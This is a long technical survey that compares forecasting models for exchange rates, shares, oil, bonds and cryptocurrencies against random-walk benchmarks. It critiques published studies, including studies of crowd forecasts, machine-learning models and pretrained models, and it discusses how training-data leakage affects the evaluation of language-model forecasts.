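For the pound, the estimated drift is +2.6% a quarter in one state and −3.8% in the other. The probabilities of staying in the same state next quarter are 89% and 92%, so an upward trend lasts about nine quarters on average and a downward one about twelve. If the forecaster is certain the pound is in the rising state today, the expected change over the next quarter is $0.893 \times 2.64 - 0.107 \times 3.81$, or about 1.95%. The expected rise over a year is 4.8%, compared with 10.6% if the state could not change. The forecast drift per quarter therefore shrinks as the horizon lengthens,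 while a constant drift adds the same amount every quarter.

The model fitted the past well. For all 13 exchange rates, Engel rejected the hypothesis that the two states had the same drift and differed only in volatility. But the model's forecasts had larger squared errors than those of the driftless random walk for 7 of the 13 rates at one quarter and for 10 at both two and four quarters, although few of the differences were significant.

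Its direction forecasts were better, with 147 of 260 correct at one quarter. If the forecasts were independent, coin tosses would do at least that well 1.7% of the time. But the 13 rates involve eight currencies, so seven of the rates determine the other six. With 140 independent forecasts, coin tosses would match the same success rate or beat it about 6% of the time. The success rate fell from 57% at one quarter to 52% at two and four quarters, where it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

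Engel suggested that the test period may have been unlucky for the model. In the Louvre Accord of February 1987, less than a year after his estimation sample ended, governments agreed to stabilize exchange rates. A model with only two states, both trending, would have had none suited to a calmer period with little drift, and he proposed adding a third. Nearly two decades later, Rossi described the evidence for models with changing parameters as mixed, with most of the favourable results coming from studies of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

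## Shares, commodities, bonds and cryptocurrencies

The driftless random walk suits currencies because their average change is small compared with their swings. Share forecasters, by contrast, usually compare their models with the historical average return, which amounts to a random walk with drift. Oil forecasters usually use today's price, and bond forecasters usually use today's yield. Today's price is also the natural choice for cryptocurrencies, because they have short histories and huge swings.

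The choice between forecasting zero and forecasting the average excess return matters most for shares. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, report a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 for US shares since 1871. This ratio is the average return in excess of Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Knowing the average would give a forecaster a mean squared error about 1.2% lower than forecasting zero every month, an improvement that few predictors of share returns match.

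### The historical average as the benchmark for shares

*Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) cites figures that put the equity premium, the average excess return on shares, at about 6% to 9% a year in developed countries. Many economists have tried to forecast when this premium will be higher or lower. For example, a high dividend relative to the share price may mean that shares are cheap and will do well.

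Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested such predictors in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008). They found that the historical average almost always forecast better than regressions on the predictors, and that most of the models were unstable. Campbell and Thompson replied with a similar test on the S&P 500 index. Their benchmark is the average excess return from 1871 up to the forecast date, and they measure the gain over it by the out-of-sample $R^2$:

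$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum (r_t - \bar r_t)^2} ,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar r_t$ is the historical average. The RMSFE ratio is $\sqrt{1 - R^2_{OS}}$, so an $R^2_{OS}$ of 0.4% means a ratio of 0.998 and one of 8% means 0.96. The measure involves only point forecasts, so the benchmark needs no variance.

Campbell and Thompson then imposed two restrictions. If a regression coefficient had the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, they used the historical average instead. If the forecast excess return was negative, they set it to zero, since investors are unlikely to hold shares that they expect to return less than Treasury bills. The table gives $R^2_{OS}$ in per cent for six of their twelve predictors. The tests start between 1927 and 1971, depending on the predictor, and end in 2004 or 2005.

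| Predictor | Monthly, unrestricted | Monthly, restricted | Annual, unrestricted | Annual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | −0.65 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 5.63 |
| Smoothed earnings–price ratio | 0.33 | 0.43 | 7.89 | 7.85 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | 0.00 | −3.38 | 1.39 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5.54 | 7.47 |
| Net share issuance | 0.34 | 0.50 | −4.27 | −2.38 |
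| Consumption–wealth ratio | −1.36 | 0.27 | −7.75 | −1.48 |

In monthly data, five of the twelve predictors beat the historical average without restrictions, and eight do with both restrictions. The restrictions improved the dividend–price forecasts most in the 1930s, when the estimated coefficient was negative and the unrestricted regression therefore forecast poorly. Even the unrestricted dividend–price regression, which does worse than the historical average by 0.65%, would probably have beaten a driftless random walk.

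The restrictions are sensible, but they use some hindsight. Campbell and Thompson took the expected sign of each coefficient from the full sample, which a forecaster in 1930 did not have. This hardly matters for valuation ratios, because value investors of the time already believed that cheap shares should do well. It matters more for predictors such as inflation, whose effect on shares is less obvious.

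Campbell and Thompson got better monthly results by estimating no coefficients at all. In the simplest version, the forecast equals the valuation ratio itself, so a smoothed earnings yield of 5% gives a forecast of 5% a year. This raised the monthly $R^2_{OS}$ for the smoothed earnings–price ratio from 0.33% to 0.97%. They note that even a false restriction can improve forecasts if it reduces estimation error by more than it adds bias. Setting a currency's drift to zero helps for the same reason.

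The advantage shrank over time, however. For the same fixed-coefficient forecast, the monthly $R^2_{OS}$ was 1.33% in 1927–1956, 0.51% in 1956–1980 and 0.01% in 1980–2005. The annual figure fell from 10.5% to 3.7% and then to 1.3%.

A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to an investor. For a risk-averse investor who adjusts their holdings each month, a predictor raises the average return by roughly $R^2/\gamma$ per month, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. With an $R^2$ of 0.43% and $\gamma = 3$, that is 1.7% a year. Part of this is a reward for taking more risk. When Campbell and Thompson allowed for that and limited borrowing, the fixed-coefficient earnings forecast was worth 0.46% a year in 1980–2005 with monthly forecasts and 0.81% with annual ones, before trading costs. They estimated variance from the last five years of returns for both the model and the benchmark, so the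 gain does not come from a better volatility forecast.

Most newer predictors have also performed poorly. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 papers published after the 2008 study, along with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation with returns even within the sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. Fewer than ten of the 29 passed both tests, even though the data included the periods in which researchers had discovered these variables. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) reports that most models in an earlier version of the 2024 paper had an $R^2_{OS}$ that was negative or barely above zero.

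The historical average therefore remains a standard benchmark. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices and Predicting the Equity Premium* (2026) uses it as one of three benchmarks for forecasts derived from option prices. Other parts of the return distribution may be easier to forecast than the mean. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* cites evidence that many variables predict quantiles of the equity premium. This evidence does not necessarily count against RW-drift-SV, because the model's quantiles also change with volatility.

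### Predictors and changing volatility

In *Sequential learning, predictability, and optimal portfolio returns*, Johannes, Korteweg and Polson tested whether predictors help an investor who also allows for changing volatility. Their two benchmarks are RW-drift-SV applied to excess returns and a model with a constant expected return and constant volatility.

They used monthly US returns from 1927 to 2007 and two predictors, the dividend yield and the net payout yield, which adds share repurchases to dividends and subtracts new issues. Each month the investor updated the estimates, allowed for their uncertainty and chose how much to put into shares. For $\gamma = 4$, the table gives each strategy's certainty equivalent, the risk-free annual return that the investor would accept in place of the strategy.

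| Volatility | Expected return depends on | One-month horizon | Two-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Nothing (constant) | 4.77% | 5.05% |
| Constant | Dividend yield | −7.04% | 4.47% |
| Constant | Net payout yield | 3.03% | 6.19% |
| Stochastic | Nothing (RW-drift-SV) | 5.52% | 5.94% |
| Stochastic | Dividend yield | 6.43% | 6.53% |
| Stochastic | Net payout yield | 6.85% | 7.67% |

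With constant volatility, both predictors made the one-month investor worse off. The model sometimes forecast high returns when markets were turbulent, and the investor bought heavily without allowing for the risk. With stochastic volatility, the same predictors added 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the RW-drift-SV result. In simulations without predictability, gains that large occurred less than 5% of the time.

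Stochastic volatility alone added 0.75 points, which was not significant. When the investor with stochastic volatility ignored the uncertainty in the estimates, the certainty equivalents fell to 4.68% with the dividend yield and 4.44% with net payout, both below that of RW-drift-SV.

These results are better evidence for predictability than beating a constant-variance benchmark, since both the model and the benchmark could adjust to volatility. But economists proposed the net payout yield in 2007, after studying most of the same data, so excluding later observations from the estimates did not prevent them from influencing the choice of predictor. The gains are also measured in investor welfare, which combines the mean, the variance and the risk of large losses, so they do not show how much the point forecast's errors fell.

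An earlier study, *Sequential Optimal Portfolio Performance* by Johannes, Polson and Stroud, found instead that adjusting to volatility alone beat strategies that also tried to forecast returns. It used S&P 500 data from 1980 to 2000, and the period probably explains much of why its result differs. Dividend yields were very low in the late 1990s and predicted poor returns, but shares kept rising until 2000.

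### Futures prices as forecasts of oil

An oil futures contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date. Central banks often use that price as a forecast, but it also depends on storage. Suppose oil costs 80 dollars a barrel, the interest rate is 4% and storing a barrel for a year costs 3 dollars. The one-year futures price can't stay far above 86.20 dollars, because traders would buy oil, store it and sell futures for a sure profit. When oil inventories are ample, the futures price is therefore close to today's oil price plus interest and storage costs, whatever price traders expect later.

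When oil inventories are low, refiners pay extra for oil they can use at once, and today's price can rise well above the futures price. This is called backwardation, and the opposite case, a futures price above today's price, is called contango. In backwardation, traders can't bring next year's oil forward to sell at today's higher price, so a large expected fall in the price can persist.

Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, compared futures prices and other forecasts with the driftless random walk from 1991 to early 2007. They used end-of-month prices and evaluated only point forecasts, so they did not specify a variance. The table converts their results to RMSFE ratios.

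| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures price | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Drift estimated from all past data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Drift equal to last month's change | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Survey of professional forecasters | – | 1.25 | – | – | 1.28 |

Futures prices were 8% less accurate than a no-change forecast a year ahead, although the difference was not significant. Adding a long-run drift barely affected accuracy. Last month's change predicted next month's poorly. Forecasts based on it come closer to the no-change forecast's accuracy at longer horizons only because Alquist and Kilian added one month's average change to the price at every horizon, instead of multiplying it by the number of months.

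They attribute the futures' larger errors mainly to fluctuations in the gap between futures and spot prices, which reflect changing fears of a shortage. Judging by their own figures, average bias seems to have mattered more. A year ahead, the oil price ended up on average 4.01 dollars above the futures forecast and 2.54 dollars above the no-change forecast. The difference between the squares of these averages accounts for about 85% of the gap in mean squared error between the two forecasts. Oil prices rose strongly toward the end of the test, which penalized any forecast below the price on the day it was made.

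Ellwanger and Snudden, in *Futures prices are useful predictors of the spot price of crude oil*, found that futures prices forecast significantly better than a no-change forecast at horizons of one to five years whenever the test period extended beyond 2014. They point out that trading in long-dated contracts had increased. Including years when the price fell as well as rose may also have helped.

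In their most striking result, end-of-month futures prices reduced the mean squared error of one-month-ahead forecasts of the monthly average price by 40% compared with a no-change forecast. But that no-change forecast used the previous month's average. As with exchange rates, using the last day's price instead would reduce the mean squared error by 46% if prices followed a perfect random walk. The 40% gain is therefore no evidence that the futures price contains more information than the current price.

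The same problem affects earlier successes. *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2011) reported forecasts of the inflation-adjusted oil price with mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of a no-change forecast at one month and 24% lower at three months. Timing alone could produce reductions of 46% and 12%. The three-month reduction was larger than timing alone could produce, so some of it might have reflected genuine predictability, but *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden) concludes otherwise. Estimating the models on end-of-period prices improved them, but they still could not beat a no-change forecast based on the end-of-period price.

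### When the futures curve is steep

When futures and spot prices are nearly equal, the futures forecast and the random-walk forecast are nearly the same, so a comparison over all months can hide what futures contribute. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, therefore grouped months by the ratio of the futures price to the spot price and left out those in which the two prices were within 5% of each other. They used end-of-month prices for 12 commodities from 2005 to 2026 and a driftless random walk as the benchmark. The table gives RMSFE ratios for forecasts 12 months ahead for energy and eight months ahead for crops.

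| Commodity | Futures at least 15% below spot | 5–15% below | 5–15% above | At least 15% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent oil | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| West Texas oil | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Gasoline | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Natural gas | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Corn | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Wheat | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

When Brent futures were at least 15% below the spot price, their forecast error was less than half that of the no-change forecast. Gains this large are rare in the exchange-rate literature. Across all commodities and maturities, the median ratio of futures error to no-change error was 0.70 in the steepest backwardation and 0.74 in the steepest contango, compared with 0.97 and 0.96 for moderate slopes. Wheat was an exception at shorter horizons, with a three-month ratio of 2.47 in steep backwardation.

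Industrial metals rarely appear in the steep groups. They are easy to store, so their futures prices usually stay close to the spot price plus carrying costs. For most of them, the driftless random walk and the futures price give practically the same forecast.

Haag and colleagues also tested a drift equal to the price change over the previous period of the same length. If oil had risen from 40 to 80 dollars over the past year, this method would forecast 160 dollars for next year. It did far worse than the other two forecasts. For Brent at 12 months, their figures imply errors between 1.2 and about 3 times those of the no-change forecast, depending on the slope of the curve. Commodity prices often rise because of a temporary shortage, and the method then predicts a further rise when a fall is more likely.

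The evidence for futures has limits. Steep curves tend to occur during a few crises, and the 12-month forecasts overlap. The ratios are published without significance tests. The year-ahead forecasts also end in July 2025, before the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused the steep backwardation that prompted the study.

Futures prices were also biased in most cases, though a biased forecast can still beat the random walk. Haag and colleagues add that errors in futures forecasts are larger when the curve is steep, but their equation for this test uses signed errors. A positive coefficient could therefore mean that prices tended to end above the forecast, even if the typical error was no larger.

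### A density contest for oil

*Quantifying time-varying forecast uncertainty and risk for the real price of oil* (Aastveit, Cross and van Dijk, 2021) uses a benchmark very close to RW-SV. It forecasts no change in the inflation-adjusted price, and its errors have stochastic volatility and a fat-tailed Student t distribution. Five economic models have the same kind of errors but different point forecasts, based on predictors such as futures prices, raw-material prices or the gap between gasoline and crude oil prices.

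Aastveit and colleagues combined the five models with Bayesian predictive synthesis, the method that did worse than RW-SV in the comparison on the pound. Its intercept and weights change over time, and the weights can be negative. For comparison, they also combined the five models with equal weights. The table covers the 238 months from March 1998 to December 2017, and the published log-score differences are assumed to be totals over that period.

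| Forecast | LPDR: 1 month | 6 | 12 | 24 | RMSFE ratio: 1 month | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 1.7 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 26.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Equal weights | −299.0 | −161.2 | −141.5 | −152.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Predictive synthesis | −13.2 | 12.6 | 47.7 | 111.0 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The futures model beats the benchmark most convincingly. It does better on both measures at every horizon, and its log-score gains are about what its smaller errors would produce, or somewhat less. Beyond one month, the other four models mostly do worse than the benchmark on the log score. The test uses monthly average prices, which may weaken the benchmark at one month.

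The results for equal weights do not fit the formula in the paper. An equal mixture of five distributions can't have a lower log score than the average of their five log scores, because the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. At the one-month horizon, the five models' LPDRs average −3.3, but the mixture's is −299. Either Aastveit and colleagues combined the distributions in some other way or the scores contain an error.

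The gains from predictive synthesis are very large at long horizons, but they need checking. The paper's equations condition each combined forecast on information up to one month before the outcome. For a 24-month forecast, the weights and the intercept should use only outcomes from at least 24 months before the one being forecast. If they used later outcomes, the gains would appear to grow with the horizon even if the price were a random walk. The gains in the table do grow this way, though real predictability could also produce that pattern. The 238 months also contain only about ten non-overlapping two-year periods. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2023.

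### Bonds and the no-change yield

A bond's price can't follow a driftless random walk, because the bond pays a fixed amount on a fixed date. Forecasters therefore apply the no-change forecast to the yield at each maturity. Suppose a bond pays 100 dollars in ten years and yields 4%, so its price is 67.03 dollars with continuous compounding. In a year it will have nine years left, and if nine-year bonds still yield today's 3.9%, its price will be 70.40 dollars. The no-change forecast of the yield thus implies a 5% rise in the price, and the forecaster can calculate this drift from today's yields without estimating it from past data.

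A competing forecast assumes that long bonds earn the same expected return as short ones. If the one-year interest rate is 3%, the expected price in a year is then only 69.07 dollars, which corresponds to a nine-year yield of 4.11%. Forecasting no change in the yield implies that investors earn about two percentage points extra for holding the longer bond. The two yield forecasts differ by 0.21 percentage points. If monthly yield changes have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so it would take many years of data to show which forecast is better.

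Stochastic volatility fits naturally into this benchmark as long as it applies to the yield. A one-percentage-point change in the yield moves the price of a nine-year bond by about 9% and that of a one-year bond by about 1%. A model of the yield therefore only has to describe how uncertain interest rates are, while a model of the price would also have to make volatility fall steadily as the bond approached repayment.

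A random walk without drift becomes an implausible model of bond yields over very long horizons. After 30 years, monthly shocks of 0.25 percentage points add up to a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval around a yield of 4% runs from about −5% to 13%. A model in which yields return slowly to an average gives a narrower range. Over short horizons, this return to the average is hard to detect. If a yield is two points above its average and half the gap closes in five years, the expected fall is 0.02 points in the first month and 0.26 points in the first year.

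### Which features make the benchmark easier to beat

The point forecast is easy to beat when the expected change is large compared with the unpredictable part. The table uses invented but plausible figures for a year ahead and assumes the forecaster knows the expected change exactly. Yield changes are in percentage points.

| Asset | Expected change | Standard deviation | RMSFE ratio against no change |
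|---|---|---|---|
| Currency with a small drift | 0.6% | 8.7% | 0.998 |
| Cryptocurrency with a drift of 1% a month | 12% | 69% | 0.985 |
| Bond yield two points above its average | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Share index | 7.2% | 15.6% | 0.91 |
| Oil in steep backwardation | −20% | 30% | 0.83 |

How the forecaster estimates the expected change matters just as much. A century of share returns gives a usable estimate of the average, so the historical average is a fair benchmark for shares, while the driftless version is too easy to beat. The cryptocurrency has a larger drift than the share index, but with monthly swings of 20%, its estimated drift would start to improve forecasts only after about 400 months, and Bitcoin has existed for barely half that long.

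In the oil example, a steep futures curve gives an expected price change without any regression, which avoids the estimation error that makes many exchange-rate models fail. But when plenty of oil is in storage, an expected rise larger than the carrying cost leads traders to buy and store oil now, which pushes up today's price until the remaining rise no longer exceeds that cost. The no-change forecast is then hard to beat by more than the carrying cost.

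Slow mean reversion favours the benchmark at short horizons and competing models at long ones, as with real exchange rates, though tests at long horizons are less conclusive.

The main weakness of RW-SV in density forecasting is its handling of sudden changes in volatility, because its volatility moves gradually. Suppose a cryptocurrency's daily standard deviation is 3%, the volatility shocks have a standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of 0.2, and the price falls by 18% in a day. A rival forecast that gives 95% weight to the RW-SV distribution and 5% to a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 9% has a log score about 8.3 points higher than RW-SV on that day. On an ordinary day, the extra component lowers the rival's score by at most 0.05 points, so the gain from one such crash offsets the losses from about 160 ordinary days.

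## Crowds and machine-learning models against the random walk

A random walk with a spread of possible outcomes around its no-change forecast gives a probability for any yes-or-no question about a price, such as whether the pound will fall by 15% at some point in the next six months.

Let $\sigma$ be the annual volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the log change over a year, and let $T$ be the time in years. A 15% fall is a log change of $\ln 0.85 = -0.163$, so a driftless random walk ends below that barrier with probability $\Phi\big(\ln 0.85/(\sigma\sqrt{T})\big)$. The chance of touching the barrier along the way is about twice as large. Once the price reaches the barrier, it is as likely to end above it as below it, so only half of the paths that touch it finish beyond it:

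$$P(\text{touch}) \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.85}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right) .$$

| Annual volatility | Chance of ending more than 15% down after six months | Chance of being 15% down at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 44% |

If only daily closing prices count, the chances are slightly lower (23% instead of 25% at a volatility of 20%), because the price can dip below the barrier and recover within a day.

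Increasing the volatility from 10% to 20% raises the probability of touching the 15% barrier from about 2% to 25%, so the forecast depends heavily on the volatility estimate. RW-SV averages the probability over many possible volatility paths. The doubling rule still holds, because volatility in that model does not depend on the direction of the price. If volatilities of 10% and 20% are equally likely, the chance of touching the barrier is 13.6%, close to the 14.6% from a constant volatility with the same average variance. Stochastic volatility matters most for extreme moves. In the same example, it raises the chance of a 25% fall from 1.0% to 2.1%.

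### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers give probabilities for future events. Niklas Lehmann's *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2025, compared Metaculus forecasts with a driftless random walk. The paper's table lists 13 questions, eleven on whether a currency would fall by more than 15% against the dollar in 2022 and two on whether the pound would fall to one dollar. In the 2022 series, 61 amateur forecasters made 2,453 predictions. Metaculus combined the predictions, giving more weight to people with better track records.

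For each day, Lehmann estimated volatility from exchange rates since January 2022, or since January 2015 for the pound. He simulated 10,000 paths to the question's deadline and calculated the share that touched the threshold. Volatility was constant along each path, so this benchmark is simpler than RW-SV. He scored both forecasters by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

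The crowd's mean squared error was 0.0725, compared with 0.0421 for the random walk. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The crowd tended to give higher probabilities than the random walk. When the crowd's forecast was 20%, the random walk's averaged about 16%.

Only the ruble fell far enough for its question to resolve yes, so low probabilities mostly scored well. Answering 0% to every question would have scored $1/13 = 0.077 while the ruble question was open and zero afterwards. The ruble crossed its threshold roughly halfway through the contest, which gives a rough average of 0.04, about the same as the random walk's score.

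In a Diebold–Mariano test, the gap between the crowd and the random walk was more than six standard errors. Lehmann adjusted the test for the strong correlation between errors on successive days, but each question has only one outcome, and 12 of the 13 concern the dollar in the same half-year. The gap in squared error, summed over the questions, is about 0.40. It would have disappeared if one more currency had crossed its threshold and the crowd had rated that crossing 20 percentage points more likely than the random walk did. The result is a good reason to show forecasters the random-walk probability before they answer, but it is weak evidence about crowds in general.

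### Machine learning on the Canadian dollar

*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, from June 2026, tested five machine-learning models on the monthly average price of the US dollar in Canadian dollars. The models included a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and three boosting methods, which build trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The predictors were past exchange rates, their recent averages and volatility, and the time of year.

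The data run from January 2017 to May 2026. The models were first trained on the 95 months to November 2024. They then forecast one month ahead for 18 months, with each new month added to the training data. The table shows RMSFE ratios calculated from the published errors. The last two columns show the published Diebold–Mariano results, where negative values favour the random walk.

| Model | RMSFE ratio | Test statistic | p-value |
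|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.25 | +3.06 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 1.28 | −2.49 | 0.023 |
| AdaBoost | 1.42 | −2.42 | 0.027 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.44 | −1.80 | 0.090 |
| XGBoost | 1.49 | −2.09 | 0.052 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.95 | −2.64 | 0.017 |

The paper concludes that linear regression significantly outperformed the random walk, but its reported forecast errors contradict this. The regression's RMSFE was 0.0197 Canadian dollars, against 0.0158 for the random walk, and every other model in the table also had a higher RMSFE than the random walk. The test compares average squared errors, so its statistic must be negative when the model's RMSFE is higher. The reported statistic for the regression is positive, which is probably a mistake.

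The benchmark was also weak because it used the previous month's average instead of the latest daily price. Averaging creates a correlation between successive monthly changes. A model that learned this correlation would have had an RMSFE about 3% below the benchmark's, and all five models had the past rates needed to learn it.

The models probably failed in part because they forecast the level of the exchange rate instead of its change. A random forest's forecast is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The highest monthly average in the initial training data was about 1.41, and the rate rose to 1.44 during the test. The forest's forecasts would therefore have tended back toward old levels. Had the models forecast the change, they could have come close to the random walk by forecasting values near zero. With only 18 test months, the study provides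 little evidence about how such a design would perform.

### When the training data contain the answer

A further problem with large pretrained models is that their training data, whether text or numbers, may include the outcomes that a researcher later asks them to forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a government loan. If a language model was trained on later text, that text probably included reports of both the loan and the surge, so the model can answer from memory when a researcher shows it the loan headline and asks what the shares will do.

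Several studies measure how much this helps:

- Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, found that language models' performance in forecasting the direction of share prices was on average 147% better, in relative terms, on data from before their training cutoffs than on later data.
- *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) found that two language models' errors in forecasting internet search trends rose by about 13% after their cutoff. The errors of two time-series models, whose training data did not include these series, changed by less than 2%, so the later period was probably not much harder to forecast.
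- *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, each on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. In share-return forecasts from news headlines, models that had trained on text from the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation.

Removing dates and names from the question may not be enough to rule out memory. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, used GPT-4o to judge whether economic news would strengthen a currency, and ran four checks for whether the model was relying on memory. When asked to guess the year of each release, the model was right about 5% of the time, against 3.4% for random guesses. It also couldn't recall the correlations between economic data and later currency returns. Izadyar also controlled for the returns of a portfolio built from what the model remembered about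 past currency moves.

The remaining check compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. A regression tested whether the two models' average signals diverged after the earlier cutoff, but not whether their accuracy did. Recall could improve the timing of a model's signals without changing their average. These checks make simple recall less likely, but they are a poor substitute for testing on data from after the training cutoff.

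Models trained on numbers can benefit from leakage too. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) separates direct leakage, in which the test series is in the training data, from indirect leakage, in which a closely related series is. For example, a model tested on the pound may have been trained on the euro's price in dollars through 2025, which reflects movements in the dollar that also affected the pound. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) called the size of the indirect effect largely unknown. The 2026 paper finds that having a series in the training data improves its measure of forecast loss by at most about 5%. That would be a small advantage in many fields, but it could matter here because the best economic models of the pound beat RW-SV by only 1% to 3% in RMSFE.

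Leakage makes models look better than they are, so it casts doubt on wins much more than on losses. For example, in the best result from *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026), the pretrained model Moirai 2.0 forecast daily returns on Google's shares with a mean absolute error 23% below the random walk's. The test period began in 2024, before the model's release, so leakage could have lowered that error.

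In the published errors for Apple, a model that lost to the random walk had a lower error than one that beat it. This can happen only if the random walk's error differed between the two comparisons, so the models were probably not tested on the same days.

### Pretrained models on futures and shares

The cleanest test of pretrained time-series models compares them with a no-change forecast on data from after their release. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) did this for futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indices. Five models, including Google's TimesFM 2.5 and Amazon's Chronos-2, received the last 400 one-minute observations and forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The inputs took four forms, including prices, returns, and returns divided by recent volatility.

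The main test covered January 2025 to spring 2026, a period that began before some of the models were released. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market had a lower mean absolute error than the no-change forecast. A second test used 39 trading days in September and October 2026, after all the models had been released, and none of its 120 combinations beat the no-change forecast either. The lowest error was 0.7% above the benchmark's in the main test and 1.1% above it in the second.

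Most of the error came from forecasting moves that were too large. If a forecast with an average of zero has a correlation of $\rho$ with the actual return, and its standard deviation is $k$ times that of the return, its $R^2$ against a forecast of zero is

$$R^2 = 2\rho k - k^2 .$$

A model whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.03 with returns beats the no-change forecast only if its forecasts vary less than 6% as much as returns do. Forecasts from Kronos, a model trained on financial data, varied about 1.5 times as much as returns. If forecasts that variable were uncorrelated with returns, they would have an RMSFE 1.8 times that of the no-change forecast, close to the ratio of 1.72 that Upadhyay reports for mean absolute errors. Rescaling forecasts with hindsight brought the best ratios for the five main models to between 0.9965 and 1.002, so the forecasts contained little useful information.

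The test would have missed a small advantage. To check its sensitivity, Upadhyay kept the sizes of real one-minute moves but gave each move a chosen probability of repeating the previous move's direction. When that probability was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test. At 70%, that forecaster passed in 10 of 11 simulated Nasdaq series when forecasting five minutes ahead, and a simple regression fitted to such data passed in 9. Chronos-2 and another pretrained model, TiRex, passed in none. The models missed a pattern that a basic method could find, but the results don't rule out a small or even profitable advantage in the real data.

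Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, ran a much larger test on daily US share returns from 2001 to 2023. Their benchmark forecasts that returns will equal the risk-free rate, which over one day is almost the same as forecasting no change in price. The large version of Chronos, used as released, had an $R^2$ of −46.9% given five days of past returns and −1.4% given 512. Further training on share returns changed these to −17.0% and −1.9%. The corresponding figures for CatBoost, a conventional boosting method, were just below zero, at −0.25% and −0.03%.

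To prevent leakage, Rahimikia and colleagues also trained new models from scratch each year, using only data available by then. A small Chronos model trained this way still had a lower $R^2$ than CatBoost, but it was useful for ranking shares. Buying the top tenth of shares by forecast each day and selling short the bottom tenth earned 36.8% a year before trading costs, compared with 47.0% for CatBoost.

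These results are compatible because a ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can rank shares correctly and still have larger squared errors than a forecast of zero. The profits also depend on very low trading costs. With costs of 0.4%, every strategy for which Rahimikia and colleagues report costs had a negative Sharpe ratio.

Language models did no better on the level of share prices. Tan and colleagues gave 16 of them recent prices and news about 30 large companies and asked for prices over the next three and seven days. All the test data came from after the models' training cutoffs. Most did about as well as pretrained time-series models and failed to beat simple forecasts such as repeating the last price. Some news items can reveal later events, so 47 specialists checked a sample of 500 and found that automated fact-checking had reduced the share with such leaks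 from 8.6% to 1.6%. Any remaining leaks would have helped the models.

There is less evidence on currencies. Upadhyay cites a 2026 test by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models did not outperform the random walk on 19 currency and bond instruments.

### High scores without forecasting skill

Some common measures would have made the models in Upadhyay's test look successful. The models' price-level forecasts had a correlation above 0.9996 with actual prices, but the no-change forecast's correlation was at least as high.

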